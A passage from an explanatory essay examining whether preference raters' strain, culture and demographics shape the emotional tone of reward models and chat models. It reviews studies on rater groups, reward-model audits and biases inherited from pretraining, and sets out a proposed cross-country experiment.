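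Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers may move between rating preferences and labelling violent or abusive material, and bring the effects of that material with them. They may also meet distressing messages while comparing replies. The second is realistic because some raters read real conversations. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal ones, to improve OpenAI's models. Smith (2025) describes similar work at Meta in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*.

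### Why more raters may not help

Averaging removes random differences in mood but, as with any lean that raters share, not a common shift. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability of choosing the effusive reply, $f$ the share of labels that strained raters give, and $\delta$ the change in their probability. The pooled preference is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the effusive reply, an even split becomes 53–47 in that reply's favor. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each reply equally often, the ideal trained model would give the effusive reply 77% of the time.

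Shared conditions also reduce how much independent information a pool contains. If raters work in groups of $n$ and any two members' answers correlate at $\rho$, survey statisticians divide the number of raters by

$$D = 1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

For groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on an even split grows from about 3 percentage points to 14, which would hide the 3-point shift. Hiring more people at the same sites hardly helps, because with this correlation no site can provide more information than 10 independent raters. Dividing the 1,000 raters into 100 groups of 10 would provide the equivalent of about 526 independent raters.

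Correlation alone makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A shared culture could produce that correlation even without strain.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has published a measurement of the correlation between preference raters, the share who work under strain, or how strain affects their choices.

### Predictions and evidence

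Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The longer raters have worked with distressing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. In affected models, the style is strongest in replies about trauma, loneliness and attachment, and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on traumatic subjects and least on neutral ones.
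4. When a user is distressed, affected models offer much more validation relative to advice and referrals.
5. When a message falls between a need for support and a safety risk, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a formulaic refusal.

Only the first concerns raters directly, and testing it in real preference work requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern trained models, which might show the same pattern because a company deliberately made them comforting, wrote a particular system prompt or used different training text. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

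The idea that strain changes raters' preferences is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described people who helped make ChatGPT less toxic, not people who compared condolences. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a wider range of labelling, including material for teaching a model to write autopsy reports, but hard conditions alone don't prove that anyone's preferences shifted. Conditions also vary. Some InstructGPT raters said in a voluntary survey that they enjoyed their work, though raters under strain may have been less inclined to respond.

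Researchers could test the central claim without any company's records by randomly assigning people to read distressing or neutral messages, with proper safeguards, and then having everyone choose between the same pairs of condolences. If the distressing messages raised the rate of choosing effusive replies from 50% to 65%, a study with about 170 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 10-point increase would take nearly 400 per group. A positive result would show that a short exposure can change labels. To find out whether months of rating work also do so, researchers would need to follow the same raters over time and record their assignments, breaks, moods and choices.

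## Whether raters' feelings carry over into trained models

Strain, pay and culture may change which condolence a rater picks, but users will notice only if training carries that change into the model. In the idealised mathematics, training carries the change over and enlarges it. In practice, reward models are imprecise, and the starting model already has tendencies from the text it was trained on. Few researchers have tested how much raters' feelings still influence the trained model under these conditions.

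### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. The participants rated 1,761 replies to prompts on gender-related topics, some of them crude or hostile. An uncensored chat model wrote the replies, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey defined emotional awareness as the ability to identify the user's emotions correctly and take them into account.

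According to the paper, Black raters scored replies 44% higher on emotional awareness than White raters, and conservatives scored them about 27% higher than liberals. These percentages are differences in odds, not in scores. An appendix to the paper's extended version (2025) gives odds ratios of 1.436 and 1.271, calculated after merging the scale's five points into three. If half of White raters agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, about 59% of otherwise similar Black raters would. If half of liberals agreed, about 56% of conservatives would.

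Ali and colleagues then trained a separate copy of each of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation and the same number of ratings for both groups in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each of the trained models' replies as 0 or 1 for emotional awareness and between 0 and 1 for toxicity.

| Groups compared | How the raters differed | How the trained models differed |
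|---|---|---|
| White and Black | White raters found replies less emotionally aware | White-trained models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |
| Liberal and conservative | Liberals found replies less emotionally aware | Liberal-trained models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| Women and men | Women found replies more toxic | Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |

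A difference of 0.046 means that about five more replies in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. This effect of the choice of raters is small, but it is more than half the 0.083 gain over the untrained models that came from training on everybody's emotional awareness ratings.

The versions trained on Black and White participants' ratings started from the same models, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the gaps between them. The gaps might be due to chance, because only 138 participants were Black. They supplied 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which also limited the matching White sample to 690. All seven models learned from these same two small sets of ratings. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on any one model, but ratings from another 138 Black participants might not have produced it. The reported significance tests cover variation within and between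 models, but not variation in who took part.

### How generous raters could produce a lower-scoring model

In all three comparisons, GPT-4o-mini scored the model trained on the stricter raters' ratings as better. Direct preference optimisation uses only which of two replies has the higher rating, so raters who readily see emotional awareness don't necessarily train a model that shows more of it. Their generosity has an effect only if it changes the order of the replies or hides differences between them.

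Generous rating could hide differences between replies because scores can't go above the top of the scale. Suppose a strict rater using a five-point scale gives 2 to a flat reply, 3 to a polite one and 5 to a warm one, while a generous rater gives them 4, 5 and 5. Both raters score the flat reply lowest, but only the strict rater scores the warm reply above the polite one. Training on the generous scores therefore does less to push a model beyond politeness.

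The generous raters may also have had a different idea of emotional awareness. Of the replies that raters called emotionally aware, they also called 20.8% toxic. One published example answers a user's anger about the killing of a child with a list of violent punishments. A rater might reasonably call that reply emotionally aware because it matches the user's anger, while GPT-4o-mini might not. A model that faithfully learned such a standard would then score lower.

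Noisier labels could lower a model's score too, although the evidence is mixed. Ali and colleagues report agreement within groups only for toxicity, where Krippendorff's alpha was higher among Black raters (0.44) than among White raters (0.35), but lower among conservatives (0.33) than among liberals (0.39).

Which explanation is right depends on what Black and conservative users would think of the finished models, and Ali and colleagues did not ask any. When they report "higher emotional awareness", they mean that GPT-4o-mini scored the replies higher. To check its scoring, they had two human experts judge 50 replies. The experts agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time on average, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the sample was so small.

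Random mistakes by the judge would make a real gap look smaller. If it failed 15% of the replies that should pass and passed 15% of those that should fail, the measured gap would be 70% of the true one. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. If the judge always wrongly failed a style of reply that Black raters value, and the model they trained used that style in five more replies per hundred, the mistakes alone would produce the whole gap.

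GPT-4o-mini's score may also measure something broader than awareness of feelings. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 on emotional awareness, which is not significantly different from the 0.083 gained by models trained on emotional awareness ratings. Perhaps any reply is more likely to pass if it doesn't insult people, which seems especially likely to matter here because the starting models were uncensored.

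### Keeping or merging the ratings

In the same project, Ali and colleagues tested the perspectivists' claim that merging raters' answers loses useful information. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on each version.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
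| The majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries meaningful information, but the versions of the training data also differed in size. Each reply had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the models roughly three times as many examples. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, which left only about 260 in the version that required full agreement. That version's poor result may have little to do with the value of disagreement.

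Averaging is a fairer comparison for majority voting because both give one label per reply, and averaging did about as well as keeping every rating. On a five-point scale, three raters often choose three different scores, which leaves no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke these ties at random. Averaging scores of 2, 3 and 5 still places the reply near the middle of the scale. The experiment is good evidence against majority votes on small panels, but weaker evidence against pooling ratings in general.

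The choice of training algorithm also mattered when the ratings stayed the same. Ali and colleagues trained models on the combined toxicity and emotional awareness ratings with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while group relative policy optimisation, which rewards each reply according to how it compares with others in its batch, raised it by 0.029. The difference of 0.055 is slightly larger than the differences between groups of raters. If one company's chatbot is colder than another's, an outsider therefore cannot infer that its raters were colder people.

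### Audits of reward models

If raters' feelings reach a chat model through a reward model, they should leave traces in the reward model's scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked for such traces in seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers 60 demographic groups gave.

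The overall match between the scores and people's opinions depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar test with the PRISM data, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. The order of the groups was more consistent across models. When Elle ranked the groups in the American surveys by how well each model matched them, two models' rankings correlated at 0.67 on average. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and did worse with some religious groups and people with more extreme politics.

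This would be surprising if reward models copied their raters, since the rater pools that companies have described tended to be well educated. The measure may partly explain it. Suppose a reward model scores both answers to a yes-or-no question equally, which converts to 50% each. Elle's measure gives it a match of 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45, but only 0.60 with a group that splits 90–10. Groups with divided opinions would then appear well represented in every model, and groups with strong shared convictions would appear neglected. Elle's results are better evidence that reward models resemble one another than of whose opinions they learned.

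Other audits also find differences between groups. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested reward models across nine characteristics, including age, gender and ethnicity. They measured how well the models agreed with each group's preferences and how they scored replies associated with each group, and found significant gaps. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between demographic groups' average scores in all eight leading reward models it examined. Most of the models showed a similar pattern, which the paper's authors suggest may come from similar training data and methods.

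A difference in scores doesn't always affect the finished chat model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model scored an identical reply higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Such a bonus cancels out in training if every reply to that prompt receives it. But the reward model also gave higher scores to replies tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which teaches a chat model to answer the groups differently. Score differences also matter when they reverse the ranking of two replies. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples in which a reward model ranked two replies one way in mainstream White English and the other way in African American Language.

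None of these audits traces a reward model's leanings back to particular raters. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, come closer. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair of replies was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. For each pair, they then calculated

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair left out})$$

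A high value means the model gets the pair right only if it has already seen the answer. If the value is low and the model still gets the pair right, it has learned something that applies to new cases.

They did this with PRISM and with a dataset called Community Alignment. In PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on recognising the style of the chat model that wrote a reply. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people who had at most finished secondary school. Nearly all these people came from a second wave of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. They did not differ from the other raters in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed.

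The second wave changed the dataset, but the reward models seem to have memorized many of its preferences individually. Training on these raters' choices did little to help the models predict what similar people would choose next. A company could therefore recruit an underrepresented group, add its labels to the pool, and still end up with a reward model that serves the group poorly.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that memorisation was greatest for pairs in which the rater strongly preferred one reply. They would rather models memorised difficult, close comparisons and relied on general rules for easy ones. On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple signs such as length, which would favour the three-paragraph condolence. The researchers also tested 84 features of the replies, 28 of them for emotion and sentiment. But apart from the strength of the rater's preference, the clearest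 predictors of memorisation were two items in the datasets' own records, namely which chat model had written a reply in PRISM and the recruitment wave in Community Alignment. These results are associations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was left out only five times.

### Leanings that reward models inherit

A chat model's emotional manner may also come from its pretraining text, the books and web pages from which it first learned language. Engineers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that reward models keep leanings from pretraining. They studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as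 an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher than Llama-based models did, and Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher. The pattern reversed in 27 negative versions, which asked, for example, for the worst thing ever. Both patterns also appeared in the word probabilities of the base models, before any preference training.

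Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both bases, using identical labels and settings. The gap was widest at the start. With about 77,000 labels, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 labels or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured relationship words even more than those based on Gemma did, and 100,000 labels did not close that gap. By comparison, PRISM yields about 57,900 pairs.

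The base model can therefore influence the result twice. For two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same message, the formula for the trained chat model gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y')} + \frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right reflects the starting model's own tendencies. The second should reflect raters' preferences, but it also includes any leaning the reward model inherited. Dividing by a small $\beta$ amplifies that leaning. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model inherits a leaning of 0.2 towards the effusive condolence, the odds of that reply rise by a factor of about 7.4, even if no rater preferred it.

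Raters still matter. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, more labels brought the two families of models closer together. Single words like "love" and "freedom" are also better evidence of values than of how intense a condolence should be. Christian and colleagues think that preference training deals effectively with style and tone, while deeper values persist from pretraining. If they are right, emotional manner may be one of the things raters influence most, but they did not test that.

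### Questionnaires about feelings

Researchers have also given chat models questionnaires normally given to people about their feelings. The answers show which feelings a model presents as desirable or likely, but they don't show that it feels anything. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Tsai's ideal affect questionnaire to the American model GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5. They told each model to imagine being a person and ran the test 100 times each in English and Chinese.

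ERNIE's average rating for ideal excitement was 4.65 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for GPT-4o, the opposite of what would be expected if models reflected their developers' cultures. The language of the prompt didn't consistently produce the expected cultural differences either. English prompts produced higher ratings than Chinese prompts for both excitement (4.52 and 4.12) and calm (4.93 and 4.72), but Tsai's theory would predict only the difference in excitement. In English, ERNIE gave calm the maximum rating in all 100 runs.

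People rarely answer like that. The Japanese and Brazilian students described earlier rated ideal calm at 3.8 and 3.9 on average. Hu and colleagues argue that preference training has replaced cultural differences with a relentlessly positive "service persona". This is plausible, since raters may well reward cheerfulness in an assistant. But they did not test the models as they were before preference training, and too little is known about either company's raters to compare them with the scores. The 100 runs are also repeated answers from one model, so their consistency is not the same as agreement among 100 people.

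Unlike the models' written answers, the generated images fit the cultural pattern. For images of success, the American image generator produced more scenes of high-arousal happiness than the Chinese one (113 versus 79), while the Chinese generator produced more calm scenes (41 versus 2). A model's written answers about ideal feelings may therefore be a poor guide to what it produces in other tasks.

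In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offer some evidence from before preference training. They asked ten models how winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. People rate gains and losses about equally strongly on this task, but eight of the nine chat models rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

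The tenth model, a 405-billion-parameter Llama with no preference training, showed the same imbalance. Its fitted ratings were about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the pattern may come from written language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. The only chat model with a mixed result was a smaller Llama from the same generation. The two Llamas differed in size and prompts, so this is not a proper before-and-after comparison, but it gives no sign that preference training added the imbalance in that family.

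Marks and Vollberg call the result for the untrained model preliminary. It comes from a single model, which the provider withdrew before they could repeat the test with corrected prompts. Recent web text also contains replies by earlier chatbots, so even an untrained model may have absorbed some raters' preferences indirectly.

The imbalance also depended on how the models were asked. It mostly disappeared when two of the models rated all the gains and losses in a single list, and in one case it reversed slightly. An imbalance that mostly disappears when a model sees the alternatives side by side may have little effect on how it ranks two condolences. Models' tendency to choose high-arousal emotions in CEDAR could likewise come from pretraining text, raters or the way the test classifies emotions, and the benchmark's results can't separate these.

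### An experiment to separate the sources

To find out how much of a rater pool's feeling reaches users, researchers would have to change the pool and keep everything else the same. They would also have to let people from every pool judge the results, because a single judge would bring back the problem with GPT-4o-mini. American and German raters would be a sensible first choice, given the difference in sympathy cards. The experiment could run as follows:

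1. Write several thousand pairs of replies to emotional messages that differ only in tone, as in the repeat-rating study proposed earlier.
2. Have raters in both countries judge the same pairs, with the same pay and equivalent instructions.
3. Divide each country's raters at random into several groups, and train a reward model and a chat model on each group's labels, always from the same base model and with the same settings.
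4. Give the finished models new messages, and ask people in both countries who took no part in the rating to choose between their replies without knowing which is which.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with a second base model.

The third step includes random groups because any two sets of raters will produce slightly different models. If models trained on two groups of Americans differ from each other as much as they differ from the models trained on Germans, the raters' nationality has not carried over. Ali and colleagues' experiment had no such control. The second base model shows whether the choice of raters matters more or less than the choice of base model.

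Let $W_{\text{US}}$ be the share of choices in which American judges pick the American-trained model over the German-trained one, and $W_{\text{DE}}$ the share in which German judges do. The difference $W_{\text{US}} - W_{\text{DE}}$ measures how much the raters in each country passed their own taste on to the model they trained. The average of the two shares shows whether one model is better overall. The numbers in the table are invented.

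| American judges who pick the American-trained model | German judges who pick it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Each pool passed on its own taste |
| 60% | 60% | The American labels produced a model that both groups prefer |
| 50% | 50% | No sign that the pools' tastes carried over |

The same comparison would settle the question about the generous raters. If Black judges preferred the models trained on Black raters' scores, and White judges preferred those trained on White raters' scores, the two groups of raters would have taught different ideas of emotional awareness. If both groups of judges preferred the models trained on White raters' scores, a loss of useful distinctions would be a better explanation.

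If each judge makes 20 choices and any two choices by the same judge correlate at 0.1, about 57 judges per country would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% split. Having the same chance of detecting a 52% to 48% split would take about 355 judges per country. Researchers would also need several models per country, because each group's model adds random variation of its own.

Labels would cost more. At 50 cents each, 100,000 would cost $50,000 per country, and the results of Christian and colleagues suggest that a much smaller number might leave the base model's leanings largely in place. Researchers could train on 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 labels to see how the raters' influence grows. For a cheaper pilot, they could start with Community Alignment, because it includes replies that several people rated. Its replies differ in content and formatting as well as emotional tone, so the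 pilot could show whether a pool's preferences carry over, but not how much of the effect comes from tone.
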